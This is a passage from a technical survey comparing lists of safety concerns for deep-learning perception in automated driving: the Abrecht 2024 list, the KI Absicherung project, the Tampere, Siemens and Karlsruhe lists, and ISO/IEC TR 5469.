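Abrecht and colleagues posted the first version of their revised list in September 2023. In the third version, dated 12 July 2024, they note that *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Vehicles* has accepted the paper. This was still the latest version as of July 2025.

Abrecht and colleagues define a safety concern more narrowly, as the source of a functional insufficiency. The definition no longer mentions traits that make safety hard to assess, but incomprehensibility is still on the list, mainly because it limits the safety argument. They also aligned their terms with the full ISO 21448 standard, replacing "triggering event" with "triggering condition" and "error" with "output insufficiency", and extended the causal chain to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle.

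The scope is narrower than in 2020, when the definition of a network included recurrent ones, which carry information from one input to the next. The new list covers non-recurrent networks trained with supervision, including variants that use few or no human labels, for perception tasks without a feedback loop. The networks must make many predictions per input, as in object detection, segmentation (assigning a class to each pixel) and optical flow (estimating how each pixel moves between frames), so a network that assigns one label to a whole image is out of scope. Abrecht and colleagues also assume that people use the system as intended and that it stays fixed, with no new type of sensor and no change in how it combines sensors. Most of their examples involve cameras.

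They put the fourteen concerns into four categories according to their main source.

| Category | Concern (2024) | Origin in the 2020 list |
|---|---|---|
| Open-world context | Highly limited specifiability of the ODD | SC-1, extended |
| | Insufficient coverage of the open-world ODD | SC-1, extended |
| | Distributional shift over time | SC-2, same |
| Data and data set preparation | Leakage in the development cycle | SC-7, same |
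| | Insufficient labelling quality | SC-8, same |
| | Susceptibility to (data) biases | SC-1, extended |
| | Domain mismatch | SC-1, extended |
| Network characteristics | Idiosyncrasies of training | New |
| | Uncertainty quantification challenges | SC-5, extended |
| | Brittleness | SC-6, same |
| | Incomprehensibility | SC-3, same |
| Analysis and evaluation | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | New |
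| | Safety-agnostic performance evaluation | SC-9, extended |
| | Unknown predictions for rare cases in the long tail | SC-4, same |

### How one concern about data became four

SC-1 changes the most. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "data distribution". The ODD distribution covers the things people describe, such as weather, roads and traffic participants. The sensor data distribution covers the pixels or laser points a particular sensor delivers under those conditions. Developers have only samples from each.

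The four new concerns are different ways the samples can fall short. Suppose a detector often misses wheelchair users. The developers may have left wheelchair users out of the ODD description, which is a specifiability problem, or included them but recorded too few, which is a coverage problem. They may have added recordings from a single hospital district, so that the network learned to associate wheelchairs with hospital entrances, which is a bias. Or the recordings may come from a different camera, which is a domain mismatch. The 2020 list puts all four under SC-1, but they require different work, probably by different people.

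Because a longer description of the ODD would not solve the specifiability problem, Abrecht and colleagues recommend recording in many real situations, so that the data includes, by chance, details nobody specified. They don't expect test tracks or synthetic images to supply such details.

Coverage is difficult because the distribution has a tail of individually rare events. If the tail is heavy, their probabilities fall so slowly towards the extremes that together they are too likely to ignore. A rare event with severe consequences can also matter as much for safety as a frequent one with mild consequences. Some gap between the data and the world will always remain, and developers have to argue that the risk from it is small enough.

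In the 2024 list, bias includes imbalances that developers introduce on purpose. Adding images of a rare class may improve its detection but also change how the network treats other classes, and tests may not reveal this side effect. Abrecht and colleagues add fairness to this concern, because a system that interacts with people should not systematically discriminate against a group that is rare in the data.

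Domain mismatch can also arise from different image processing, or from artificial images that don't represent the target conditions. In training data, the mismatch may cause the network to learn the wrong features, and in test data it makes the estimate of on-road performance wrong. Developers who mix sensors carefully can use the variety to improve training or test robustness.

### The concerns that stayed and the two that widened

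Abrecht and colleagues mark six concerns as unchanged, though the content of some has changed. Brittleness now includes errors caused by context. In one published example, pasting a guitar onto a picture of a monkey led a network to detect a person. Brittleness also includes instability over time, as when a detection flickers from frame to frame and disrupts the software that tracks objects. The labelling concern now applies to labels from sensors and algorithms as well as from people. On leakage, Abrecht and colleagues cite research on machine-learning competitions, where repeated evaluation on a hidden test set still leaked information. The leaks could make performance figures unreliable, though they did not necessarily lead developers to choose the wrong model.

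The title of the concern about rare situations no longer includes the word "critical". Abrecht and colleagues note that not every rare case is difficult, even if it was missing during development. A single type of sensor may also be unable to handle some cases, such as a pedestrian who is almost completely hidden.

SC-5 widened from unreliable confidence to uncertainty in general. Aleatoric uncertainty is in the data, as with a blurred image, and a single network can learn to estimate it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model hasn't learned, and estimating it takes more than one ordinary run of the network, such as the repeated runs of Monte Carlo dropout. The later paper also mentions ontological uncertainty, which both the model and the system may be unable to quantify. The clearest example is probably a kind of object the developers never provided for. Softmax probabilities are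 unsuitable here because they cover a fixed set of classes and always add up to 1. A network's estimate of its own uncertainty can also be wrong for the same reasons as its other outputs, which is a further reason for caution about the five pairings with confidence output in the 2020 table.

The concern about metrics now extends to test sets. If a test set contains mostly large, fully visible objects, a high average score is little evidence of good performance on the road. The expanded list therefore recommends dedicated test sets and slices, which are subsets of the data chosen for a particular property. These need not follow the natural distribution. The 2020 list treated the same difficulty mainly as an obstacle, because adding rare scenes distorts the statistical estimate. Developers can avoid the conflict by keeping a random test set for average performance and separate slices for specific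 dangers, without merging the results. The concern also includes inference latency, the time the network takes on the car's computer, because a late prediction can do as much harm as a wrong one.

### The two new concerns

In the 2020 list, training was a black box that turned data into weights. Abrecht and colleagues added "idiosyncrasies of training" because the choices made during training can cause weaknesses that need their own analysis. For example, the frequency of situations in the data already reflects how often a car is exposed to them, but developers must add severity themselves, for instance by giving each example a weight wᵢ in the loss:

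L_w(θ) = −Σᵢ wᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

A weight of 10 has the same effect on this sum as including the example ten times. Either way, training puts more emphasis on getting that example right and relatively less on the others. Adversarial training has a similar trade-off, since it can reduce accuracy on ordinary images or robustness to other kinds of disturbance. Developers therefore need to justify their choices of data, loss, architecture and training settings, and provide evidence about possible harmful effects.

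The other new concern is the gap between what people intend, what they specify and what they get. An incomplete description of the ODD makes the specification differ from the intention. Training leaves much of the network's behaviour open, so the implementation differs from both. Testing can't fully close these gaps, since test data have the same limits. Abrecht and colleagues acknowledge that intentions and requirements arguably belong in systems and safety engineering rather than in a list about networks. They included the concern because learned functions make the gaps worse, and to make clear that systems, safety and machine-learning engineers have to work on them together.

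### Overlapping concerns and missing mitigations

Several of the fourteen concerns overlap because they are sorted by main source, so that each team gets the part it can act on. Distribution shift appears twice, once as change in the world over time and once as domain mismatch. An aging camera and a different type of camera can both alter the pixels, but the first requires monitoring after release and the second requires attention when developers assemble the data. Uncertainty also has sources in the open world, but it is listed with the network characteristics because most of the difficulties come from using a network. Domain mismatch can introduce biases, and rare cases appear under both coverage and evaluation. The fourteen concerns are therefore not all independent, and one defect in a detector may belong under several of them.

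The 2024 paper has no counterpart to the mitigation table, because Abrecht and colleagues wanted a list that people could reuse across projects, and mitigations need to be adapted to each project. They still mention individual measures, including a test set that developers never see, monitoring for unfamiliar inputs and safety-aware metrics. They expect people who develop mitigations to state which concerns a method addresses, and to what extent.

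Because the table is missing, anyone building a safety case has more work to do. The 2020 pairings carry over fairly easily to the six unchanged concerns, but engineers would have to divide the five mitigations for SC-1 among its four successors, and the two new concerns have no earlier pairings.

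## The KI Absicherung project: insufficiencies, concerns and about eighty safety mechanisms

The 2020 Bosch table matched concerns with mitigation approaches but did not show how well each approach works or how much mitigation is enough. KI Absicherung, the publicly funded project behind part of that work, addressed these questions for pedestrian detection only. Its members developed and tested mitigations, merged three lists of network weaknesses into one, and worked out how to turn a concern into evidence for a safety case.

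### Partners, budget and test case

The project ran from 1 July 2019 to 30 June 2022. Volkswagen led it, and the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS was deputy leader and scientific coordinator. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's closing press release, *Safe AI for autonomous driving*, the budget was €41 million, of which the German economics ministry paid €19.2 million. The partners sought an industry consensus on how to argue that an AI-based function is safe, and planned to take their results to the committee working on ISO/PAS 8800 and to ASAM, a standards association for vehicle development and testing.

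Sources give different numbers of partners because they count differently. The press release names 24 partners (four carmakers, five suppliers, seven technology companies and eight research institutions) and separately lists three external technology partners and a project management company. Including these gives 28, the number in Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*. The 28 do not include fortiss, a Munich research institute, although fortiss' *KI Absicherung* describes the institute's contributions, including a framework for finding failures with large numbers of altered inputs.

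The partners built several pedestrian detectors for single frames from a camera or lidar. Opel's network drew two-dimensional boxes around people, BMW's drew three-dimensional boxes, and the University of Heidelberg's estimated body poses (Hüger, 2021, *Towards Safe AI for Automated Driving*). The images were largely computer-generated. Developers can place a synthetic pedestrian anywhere and get an exact label, but the results may not carry over to real images.

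*KI-Absicherung* (Nagel, 2022), the closing report of the supplier Valeo, says that for the project's benchmarks the partners considered cross-validation, in which developers train a network several times on different divisions of the data to see how much the results vary. They decided against it because it needed too much computing time. Small differences between the scores of two mitigations are therefore hard to interpret.

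### Five "lacks" and their causes

By the end of 2019, Valeo and other partners had drawn an overview of performance indicators as a graph that would fill about sixteen A4 pages. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) summarizes the graph's main points and sorts the insufficiencies of deep networks into five "lacks".

| Lack of | Where engineers notice it | Example |
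|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Inputs distributed differently from the training data | A network trained in European cities is less accurate in Asian ones |
| Robustness | Disturbed inputs | Dirt or insects on the lens, adversarial stickers |
| Explainability | Inner workings | Nobody can establish which features led to a decision |
| Plausibility | Output | A pedestrian in a physically impossible place, high confidence in a wrong answer |
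| Efficiency | Hardware requirements | A slow network leaves little computing power for redundant ones |

Sämann and his co-authors traced these insufficiencies to two kinds of causes, by analogy with nature and nurture. Inherited causes lie in the principles of current AI, and they accepted these as given because they expected little short-term success from alternatives. Acquired causes arise in development, from how developers specify the ODD and data, design and train the network, and process its output. For example, an unbalanced data set can make an insufficiency worse.

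The rest of the chain resembles the one in ISO 21448, but the starting point differs from the Bosch list's. Willers and colleagues class poor labels and unrepresentative data as safety concerns, whereas in this scheme they are acquired causes, one step before the insufficiency.

Sämann and colleagues claimed that their five categories cover the insufficiencies of deep networks comprehensively. The claim is plausible because the categories follow the places where engineers can look: the input, the inside of the network, the output and the hardware. But engineers could still miss weaknesses in each place, and one ordinary error fits the categories badly. A network might overlook a clearly visible pedestrian in an undisturbed image that closely resembles its training data. Neither a shift nor a disturbance in the input explains this error, and the output is physically plausible because a stretch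 of pavement can be empty.

For mitigation, they listed "safety mechanisms" at seven stages of development, from the choice of architecture to maintenance. These include methods that improve a network and tools that only analyse it. They acknowledged that formal verification, which tries to prove properties of a network mathematically, did not scale to modern networks. They knew of no solid way to measure how well a data set covers the input space, and they could not recommend any mechanism for objects whose appearance changes after release. They also left the link between individual mechanisms and insufficiencies to future work, so the paper has no equivalent of the 24 pairings in the Bosch table.

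In the first half of 2020, the partners added a safety argument to the graph and changed its list of insufficiencies. *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception in Automotive Applications* (Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues, 2020) describes these changes and lists four insufficiencies: black-box nature, simple performance issues, incorrect internal logic and instability. Efficiency is not a separate item. The overlooked pedestrian fits easily under simple performance issues. Incorrect internal logic seems to cover a network that relies on a few parts of the body and fails when something hides them, a case that Sämann and his co-authors mentioned only when discussing tests.

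The three lists are not independent. Sämann also co-wrote the paper led by Schwalbe, as did Shervin Raafatnia, who wrote the Bosch list with three others. Sämann and his co-authors thanked two of those three for discussions. Agreement among the lists is therefore weak evidence that any of them is complete.

### One catalogue in three groups

By September 2021 the project had combined the three lists. Hüger presented the result as "DNN-specific safety concerns" in three groups, related to data, network characteristics, and metrics. The project kept Bosch's broad 2020 definition of a concern.

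The fullest public version of the catalogue is probably in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023), a talk given for the supplier Continental. The talk introduces the project and then lists twelve concerns without attribution, so the project's internal catalogue may differ. The right-hand column compares these concerns with the earlier lists.

| Group | Concern | Counterpart in the earlier lists |
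|---|---|---|
| Data | Labelling quality | Bosch SC-8 |
| | Separation of training and test data | Bosch SC-7 |
| | Representativity | Bosch SC-1 |
| | Inadequate ODD specification | An acquired cause in Sämann and colleagues |
| | Distributional shift over time | Bosch SC-2 |
| | Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | Bosch SC-4 |
| AI specifics | Unreliable confidence information | Bosch SC-5 |
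| | Brittleness, including lack of stability over time | Bosch SC-6, lack of robustness |
| | Incomprehensible behaviour | Bosch SC-3, lack of explainability |
| | Insufficient plausibility | Lack of plausibility |
| Metrics | Safety-relevant metric | Bosch SC-9 |
| Others | Lack of algorithmic efficiency | Lack of efficiency |

The catalogue consists of the nine Bosch concerns and three additions, all of which have counterparts in the paper by Sämann and colleagues. Simple performance issues and incorrect internal logic do not appear under those names. Efficiency needed its own group because it concerns neither the data nor the correctness of the output. Abrecht and colleagues later classified slow inference under metrics instead.

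Lack of generalisation is no longer on the list because it is now treated as a result of the safety concerns. In the diagrams of both Hüger and Schwalbe, the concerns lead to a functional insufficiency called "insufficient generalisation capability", which a triggering event such as snow then turns into a wrong output. This makes the concerns' place in the causal chain clear, but a single insufficiency is too broad to show engineers what to look for in a particular detector. It also fits some concerns poorly, since a slow network may generalise well and a misleading metric hides weaknesses without necessarily creating them.

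### The mechanisms

Hüger said the partners were developing and evaluating about 80 mechanisms. Nagel describes four classes by analogy with medicine. Some mechanisms observe the network from outside, as a doctor looks for symptoms. Introspective mechanisms measure what happens inside it, others intervene to change it, and the fourth class combines the other three. The 80 mechanisms therefore include diagnostic tools as well as remedies.

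One remedy for adversarial brittleness is a Wiener filter. Adversarial changes can be invisible in an image but still leave strong traces in its frequencies, the fine and coarse patterns that make it up. The filter converts each input image into frequencies, multiplies them by values calculated in advance, and converts the result back into an image, which is then passed to the unchanged network.

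Project members also surveyed the wider research. Sebastian Houben and Michael Mock, who wrote the 2021 survey with 39 others, summarise it in the Lamarr Institute's *The path to secure AI*. They sort methods into eight categories: dataset optimisation, robustness, explainability, uncertainty, aggregation (combining several models or points in time), verification and validation, architecture, and compression. These research fields don't match the catalogue one to one. For example, uncertainty methods address unreliable confidence directly, while a change of architecture may affect several concerns at once. According to Houben and Mock, most published work addresses only a small part of the problem, so a full safety argument will generally need to combine several metrics and measures.

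They give an example of how a single metric can mislead. A detector finds every female pedestrian and no male ones, and reports 50% confidence for every pedestrian. If half the pedestrians are women, the confidence matches the share of correct answers, so the expected calibration error is zero even though the confidence is useless for any individual pedestrian.

### How a concern becomes evidence

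*An Integrated Approach to a Safety Argumentation for AI-Based Perception Functions* (Mock, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) sets out the project's overall method. Engineers first analyse the hazards of the driving function, derive safety goals from them, and break the goals down into requirements for the network. Meanwhile, developers specify the function and its ODD, collect data and train the network. Hüger's diagram of the method places the safety concerns, the mechanisms, and the metrics used to check whether the mechanisms work between these two strands. The results support an assurance case in the Goal Structuring Notation, which Burton and colleagues had also used in 2017.

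The requirements form a safety contract, which states what the network guarantees and under which assumptions. Fraunhofer suggests assumptions such as pedestrians between 50 and 250 centimetres tall, 3 to 50 metres away and less than half hidden. Project members gave an example acceptance criterion that requires a remaining accuracy rate (RAR) of 95%, with the remaining errors spread equally over all scenarios. The RAR is the share of inputs for which the network is right and its confidence exceeds a threshold such as 70%.

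A rate of 95% is acceptable only if other parts of the car catch nearly all of the remaining cases. If q is the share of those cases that the other sensors and monitors also miss, the probability of overlooking a pedestrian is

p = (1 − RAR) · q

If q were 0.001, for example, the car would miss 5 pedestrians in 100,000. If fog blinds both the camera and the lidar, q rises sharply in the scenes where the network performs worst. Requiring errors to be spread equally guards against a network that reaches 95% on average but fails on most wheelchair users.

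Project members then adapted the model of faults, errors and failures by Avižienis and colleagues. In their version, a failure is a breach of the safety contract, and the erroneous state that leads to it is an insufficiency of the network. Causes of insufficiencies include limitations in the training data and faults in execution. Engineers can make insufficiencies less likely during design or limit their effects during operation. Some conditions, such as the scarcity of critical scenes to record, weaken both kinds of intervention. The model leads to four kinds of evidence.

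| Kind of evidence | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Residual failure rates | Share of pedestrians missed in a test set | Engineers can't test enough inputs to extrapolate safely |
| Evaluation of insufficiencies | Performance under noise, blur or rain | Covers only weaknesses that engineers think to measure |
| Effectiveness of design-time controls | Coverage of the training data | Often supports only a qualitative argument |
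| Effectiveness of operation-time controls | How well a monitor separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs | The monitor needs adequate data of its own |

Failure rates alone would be enough evidence if engineers could test a sufficiently large and representative sample, but that is possible only for trivial functions. Engineers use the other evidence to justify extrapolating from the tests they can run.

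Machine-learning and safety specialists had previously worked separately, so the project formed small groups called evidence workstreams to produce this evidence. Each had four roles. The method developer implemented a measure against an insufficiency and specified the data and metrics it needed. The data engineer managed the data set and checked its coverage. The test engineer designed tests of the measure's effectiveness, and the safety engineer decided whether the results were valid evidence for the assurance case.

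A group first ranked a catalogue of possible measures for each insufficiency. It designed the tests before implementing the chosen measures, and the data engineer checked whether there were enough data for a statistically significant result. If a measure was ineffective, the group combined it with others or chose another from the catalogue. It could also ask for changes to the requirements or the system architecture.

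For brittleness, the group had to decide which disturbances were reasonable, using the ODD, the sensor specifications and an analysis of the data. The metric was the network's performance on images with those disturbances. One countermeasure was AugMix, which trains a network on mixtures of altered versions of each image. Its evaluation used 14 kinds of corruption absent from training, so that the network couldn't do well simply by having learned them. If performance stayed at the required level under all required conditions, engineers could call the network robust and enter the test report as evidence. The safety argument therefore depends heavily on which disturbances people choose.

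Evidence work could also uncover weaknesses that nobody had listed. In one analysis, project members plotted each pedestrian's size in the image against how well the detected area overlapped with the true one. Larger pedestrians generally scored better, but a cluster of large ones scored poorly. Some of the images in that cluster showed people on bicycles, which gave the project members a hypothesis to test, that the network detected cyclists badly. The catalogue's item on representativity could have led them to the same question only if someone had thought of cyclists.

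Project members believed that a convincing assurance case for a learned function is possible if the system's design accounts for the network's insufficiencies and engineers can determine the remaining failure rate with enough confidence. Someone must also decide how much remaining risk society and the law will accept, which the project left open.

### Which results are public

The partners defined 147 results, including 81 documents and 31 pieces of software. Their contract set different levels of confidentiality and permitted use, to protect the partners' interests while making some results available to outsiders. The consortium keeps the large graph on its own file server, but the papers describing it are public, as are the survey of methods and the general approach to the assurance case. Project members also ran a yearly workshop at major computer-vision conferences. The workshop accepted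 13 papers in 2020 and 15 in 2021.

Partners wrote separate final reports on their own parts of the project. Nagel's report for Valeo has 169 pages and includes chapters on the pedestrian detectors, the synthetic data, the mechanisms and the overall safety strategy. *KI Absicherung* (Gimm and Schicktanz, 2022) is the German Aerospace Center's report. The German National Library of Science and Technology added two more reports to its open-access repository in 2026. *KI-Absicherung partnerspezifischer Abschlussbericht* (Gottschalk, Bracke and colleagues, 2022) covers the University of Wuppertal's work, and *Individueller Abschlussbericht der Intel Deutschland GmbH im Verbundprojekt KI Absicherung* (Grau, Günther and Hagn, 2023) covers Intel's.

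## Lists from researchers outside the project

The three lists that KI Absicherung merged had authors in common. Outside researchers are more likely to notice something those authors overlooked, provided they don't start from the same material. A group in Finland criticised the Bosch list and wrote its own. A team around Siemens built on the Bosch list, and a group in Karlsruhe returned to the five "lacks" of Sämann and colleagues.

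### The Tampere list

Bakhshi Germi and Rahtu (2022), of Tampere University, presented *A Practical Overview of Safety Concerns and Mitigation Methods* at SafeAI 2022, a workshop on AI safety. Their list covers visual deep learning in general. Bakhshi Germi (2024) reprinted the paper in a doctoral dissertation, *Deep Neural Classifiers in Safety-Critical Applications*, whose examples include forestry machines and port cranes as well as cars.

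Bakhshi Germi and Rahtu complained that some goals in earlier lists, including those of Willers, Schwalbe and their colleagues, were vague, and that the lists didn't explain how to reach these goals or what to do if one proved unreachable. The complaint is partly fair. Willers and colleagues discuss the limits of many mitigations, but their table has no fallback for a mitigation that fails. The Tampere list orders its concerns by stage of development and gives each one a mitigation, a discussion of the mitigation's limits and, in all but one case, a backup plan.

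| Stage | Concern | Mitigation | Limitation | Backup plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Incomplete data set | Detectors for unfamiliar inputs, learning new classes in use, adversarial training | Lower accuracy, slow methods, attacks that keep changing | Several models that vote |
| | Inadequate data set | Adapting the network in use, combining sensors | Needs a good initial network and good samples from use | Store inputs from use and replace old training data with them |
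| | Insufficient or noisy data set | Noise-tolerant losses, relabelling, augmented or synthetic images | Label noise varies with the image, and synthetic images may not match the world | More realistic simulation |
| | Ill-matched architecture | Automated search for a model and its settings | Computing cost | None |
| Evaluation | Incompatible metrics and benchmarks | Different costs for different errors, test sets of hazardous scenarios | Needs experts, and companies don't share their benchmarks | A body that several companies fund together |
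| | Black-box behaviour | Maps of the pixels that matter most, inspection of learned features | Doesn't satisfy existing standards | Safety-case arguments |
| Use | Defective hardware | Functional safety standards, redundancy, then image clean-up | Bad light corrupts images without any hardware fault, and clean-up can damage a good image | Reject uncertain outputs |

The three data concerns come from four conditions that a training set should meet. It should be complete (it contains samples from the whole output space of the task), adequate (its distribution matches the real world), ample (it is large enough) and clean (it is well labelled). The list combines the last two conditions into one concern.

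Much of this matches the Bosch list, which also covers unrepresentative data, change over time, labels, metrics and incomprehensibility. The concern about architecture is new, and came two years before Abrecht and colleagues included the choice of architecture in "idiosyncrasies of training". The concern about hardware is also new, though Bakhshi Germi and Rahtu acknowledge that it is hardly specific to deep learning. It matters for a perception network when a mild fault adds noise to the image, because the network may then make mistakes even if the image looks normal to a person.

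Two Bosch concerns, the separation of test and training data and unreliable confidence, have no item of their own in the Tampere list. Unreliable confidence appears there mainly as a result of incomplete data. Adversarial attacks also come under incomplete data, whereas Willers and colleagues put them under brittleness, a trait of the network. The difference could affect the remedy, since an engineer using the Tampere list would first look for missing data.

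The two groups disagree most clearly about learning on the road. Bakhshi Germi and Rahtu recommended fine-tuning the network during use with small batches of new data, and called the requirements hard but not impossible to meet. Willers and colleagues had advised against learning in the car. A network that changes itself on the road may also no longer match the evidence in its safety case. The dissertation moves closer to the Bosch position. It still discusses adaptation in use, but suggests combining several sensors with retraining at regular intervals.

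The paper lists seven concerns and claims to be complete, but its authors' slides for the same workshop list nine, because they separate metrics from benchmarks and add a hostile environment. The dissertation lists eight, because it keeps the environment but merges metrics and benchmarks again. The content changes little, since the paper already discusses bad light and blur under hardware.

Rejecting uncertain outputs is both a mitigation for incomplete data and the last fallback for corrupted images, so the list depends heavily on it. The dissertation includes a test of one version. The classifier has random weights, so each run on the same image gives slightly different scores. After k runs, every class has a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ. The method compares M, the class with the highest mean, with every other class i:

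Zᵢ = (μ_M − μᵢ) / √(σ_M²/k + σᵢ²/k)

It accepts M only if every Zᵢ exceeds a threshold, and the result depends heavily on the number of runs. If the two best classes have means of 0.7 and 0.6, both with a standard deviation of 0.2, ten runs give Z ≈ 1.1 and a hundred give Z ≈ 3.5. A threshold of 2 would therefore reject the answer after ten runs and accept it after a hundred, although the network is no more certain about the image.

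Bakhshi Germi compared this method with rejecting answers that have a low softmax probability. Both methods were tested on object classes missing from the training data and on distorted images. They were scored by the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate, where higher is better.

| Test | Proposed method | Softmax baseline |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR images, unfamiliar classes | 0.89 | 0.52 |
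| COCO objects, unfamiliar class | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| COCO objects, partly hidden | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| COCO objects, darkened | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The area under the curve includes only the part that is valid for each method, so a score of 0.5 does not indicate guessing, as it usually would. The proposed method did better in every test, but both methods did much worse on distorted images than on unfamiliar classes. The backup plan for defective hardware therefore relies on rejection where the method is weakest.

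### From a concern to a requirement that can fail

The Tampere list suggests ways to address each concern but not how to check whether they have worked. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), from Siemens, the Technical University of Munich and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS, proposed a method for checking this in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*. The method is meant for any autonomous system, and they demonstrated it on a driverless regional train.

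They took the definition of a safety concern from Willers and colleagues and started from the nine Bosch concerns. They then used the expanded version in *AI Hazard Management* (2023), an earlier paper by Schnitzer and three others that proposes a preliminary list of AI hazards and applies it to a power grid. The items they mention include problems with synthetic data, poor model design choices and inadequate specification of the ODD.

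The method has four steps:

1. A team of AI, safety and domain experts picks the concerns that matter for the application and adds any that are missing. A project without synthetic data can drop the concern about it.
2. The team breaks each concern down into goals specific enough to measure. Nobody can measure robustness in general, but engineers can measure robustness to fog.
3. For each goal, the team writes one or more verifiable requirements, which the evidence either meets or fails.
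4. Engineers apply metrics and mitigations at the relevant stage of the system's life cycle, and repeat this until the system meets every requirement.

The results go into a table with a row for each combination of concern, life-cycle stage, requirement and measure. An engineer can filter the table, for example to see everything due during data collection, and can see which concerns have no measure.

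The case study covers one component of the train, a network that classifies each pixel of a camera image as track or not track. Schnitzer and colleagues worked through three concerns and derived ten requirements from them.

| Concern | Goal | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate data labels | A sound labelling process | The process follows quality guidelines; annotators take a test on them |
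| | Known label accuracy and effect of errors | People review more than x% of the labels; deliberate label errors change performance by at most a set amount |
| | Automatic detection of bad labels | Staff correct or remove every image whose label score is below a threshold |
| Problems with synthetic data | Similar performance on real and synthetic images | The difference is at most a set amount |
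| | Similar processing inside the network | Neuron activations on the two kinds of image differ by at most a set amount |
| Lack of robustness | Adversarial attacks are irrelevant here | Experts approve an argument for this |
| | Robustness to conditions in the ODD | Performance reaches a threshold for each condition |
| | No unknown weaknesses | Performance reaches a threshold on examples from a search for new weaknesses |

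The performance measure is intersection over union, which divides the number of pixels that both the network and the label mark as track by the number that at least one of them marks. If the network marks 900 pixels, the label marks 1,000 and they share 800, the score is 800/1,100, or about 0.73. The requirement on synthetic data compares the average scores, written PI for performance indicator:

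|PI(D_real) − PI(D_synth)| ≤ ε

A network that scored 0.3 on both sets would meet this requirement, so the requirement works only alongside a minimum score. Schnitzer and colleagues noted that the result also depends heavily on the data sets chosen for the comparison, so they added the check on neuron activations, which can show whether the network processes the two kinds of image differently even when its scores match.

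Engineers can test robustness to sensor noise, dust on the lens, bad weather and partly hidden tracks one at a time by altering real images, although they must show that the altered images resemble real conditions. The goal of having no unknown weaknesses is harder to turn into a requirement, because a good score on the examples that a search has found doesn't rule out weaknesses that the search missed.

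For adversarial attacks, the only requirement is that experts accept an argument. The project's risk analysis had judged it very unlikely that anyone would craft such an attack on the train. That may be reasonable for a railway and make the concern irrelevant there, but the network is still as vulnerable as before. Car developers would find the same argument harder to make, since anyone can put a sticker on a stop sign.

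Schnitzer and colleagues reported no measurements, and they left x, ε and all the other thresholds open. They called the method practical and effective, but their case study showed only how to write the requirements. Nobody has yet used those requirements to tell a safe track detector from an unsafe one. Willers and colleagues left open how much mitigation is enough, and the method requires a named team to answer that with a specific number and defend it. Schnitzer and colleagues warned that fixed thresholds for a single component can create false confidence, and that dealing with every concern still gives no estimate of how likely the system is to cause harm.

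### Risk ratings for the five "lacks"

Neither list ranks its concerns by risk, and recent literature reviews don't necessarily help. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) covers 51 papers from 2018 to 2023, selected from 1,014 search results. But it reviews SOTIF as a whole, and mentions biased and incomplete data, poor generalisation and poor robustness as background.

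Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), of the FZI research centre and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, rated such weaknesses directly in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*. They used the five "lacks" of Sämann and colleagues because they considered the properties in ISO/PAS 8800 too broad for vehicle perception and those in ISO/IEC TR 5469 too far removed from the technical behaviour of networks. Their items therefore come from KI Absicherung and not directly from the Bosch list. Pavlitska also appears to have co-written the project's survey of methods, under the spelling Pavlitskaya.

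They analyze each shortcoming with both the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 and the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. In the threat analysis, engineers rate how much damage an attack could do and how feasible it is. The system they analyze is a camera-based perception network in a car of at least SAE Level 3, which drives itself under certain conditions and may ask the driver to take over.

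| Lack of | Hazard | Highest security risk | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The car misses an object in unfamiliar conditions | High | Data augmentation, detection of unfamiliar inputs, uncertainty estimates, retraining |
| Efficiency | Late output keeps the car from braking or steering in time | Medium | Faster models, better scheduling |
| Explainability | Engineers can't debug the network, so failures stay hidden | Medium | Explanation methods, logging |
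| Plausibility | A false obstacle triggers a wrong manoeuvre | Medium | Plausibility checks |
| Robustness | Crafted inputs cause a crash or a missed object | High | Robust and adversarial training, attack detection, checks on training data |

The threat analysis shows how an attacker could exploit weaknesses that otherwise look like pure performance problems. For example, flickering lights could slow down perception, and an attack is easier to hide in a network whose decisions nobody can trace. Pavlitska and colleagues rated five of their nine threat scenarios as high risk, all of them under generalisation or robustness. In one, a sticker makes the network see an empty road where there is a vehicle, the kind of attack that the train project had dismissed.

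The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, not based on accident data or experiments, and they are not entirely consistent. Implausible outputs get a milder controllability rating because a driver might regain control, but the robustness rating is based on a car of Level 4 or above, which has no driver to fall back on. The hazard listed for lack of explainability is also more a difficulty for engineers than an event on the road, and Pavlitska and colleagues describe this lack as not directly hazardous.

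Pavlitska and colleagues mostly write their safety goals as the opposites of five weaknesses, such as ensuring that the network is robust to manipulation. These goals are less detailed than the weaknesses they come from, as were similar goals by Burton and colleagues in 2017. The treatments are more specific but cover only the five weaknesses. Pavlitska and colleagues mention poor labelling as a possible cause of these weaknesses but don't assess it separately, so a team working from the table alone would find no treatment for bad labels or for a test set that overlaps with the training data.

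## ISO/IEC TR 5469: risk factors for AI in safety functions of any industry

Pavlitska and colleagues chose the five "lacks" partly because they found the properties in ISO/IEC TR 5469 too far removed from the technical behavior of networks. The gap exists because the document covers every industry and every kind of AI, not only perception networks.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a 73-page technical report published in January 2024. It contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. The joint ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI prepared it. According to Egawa and Mariani (2022), who presented the draft in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, the subcommittee worked with the team that maintains IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard for electrical and electronic systems. ISO 26262 adapts that standard for cars.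 The central idea of IEC 61508 is the safety function, such as an emergency stop, which keeps a machine in a safe state or brings it into one.

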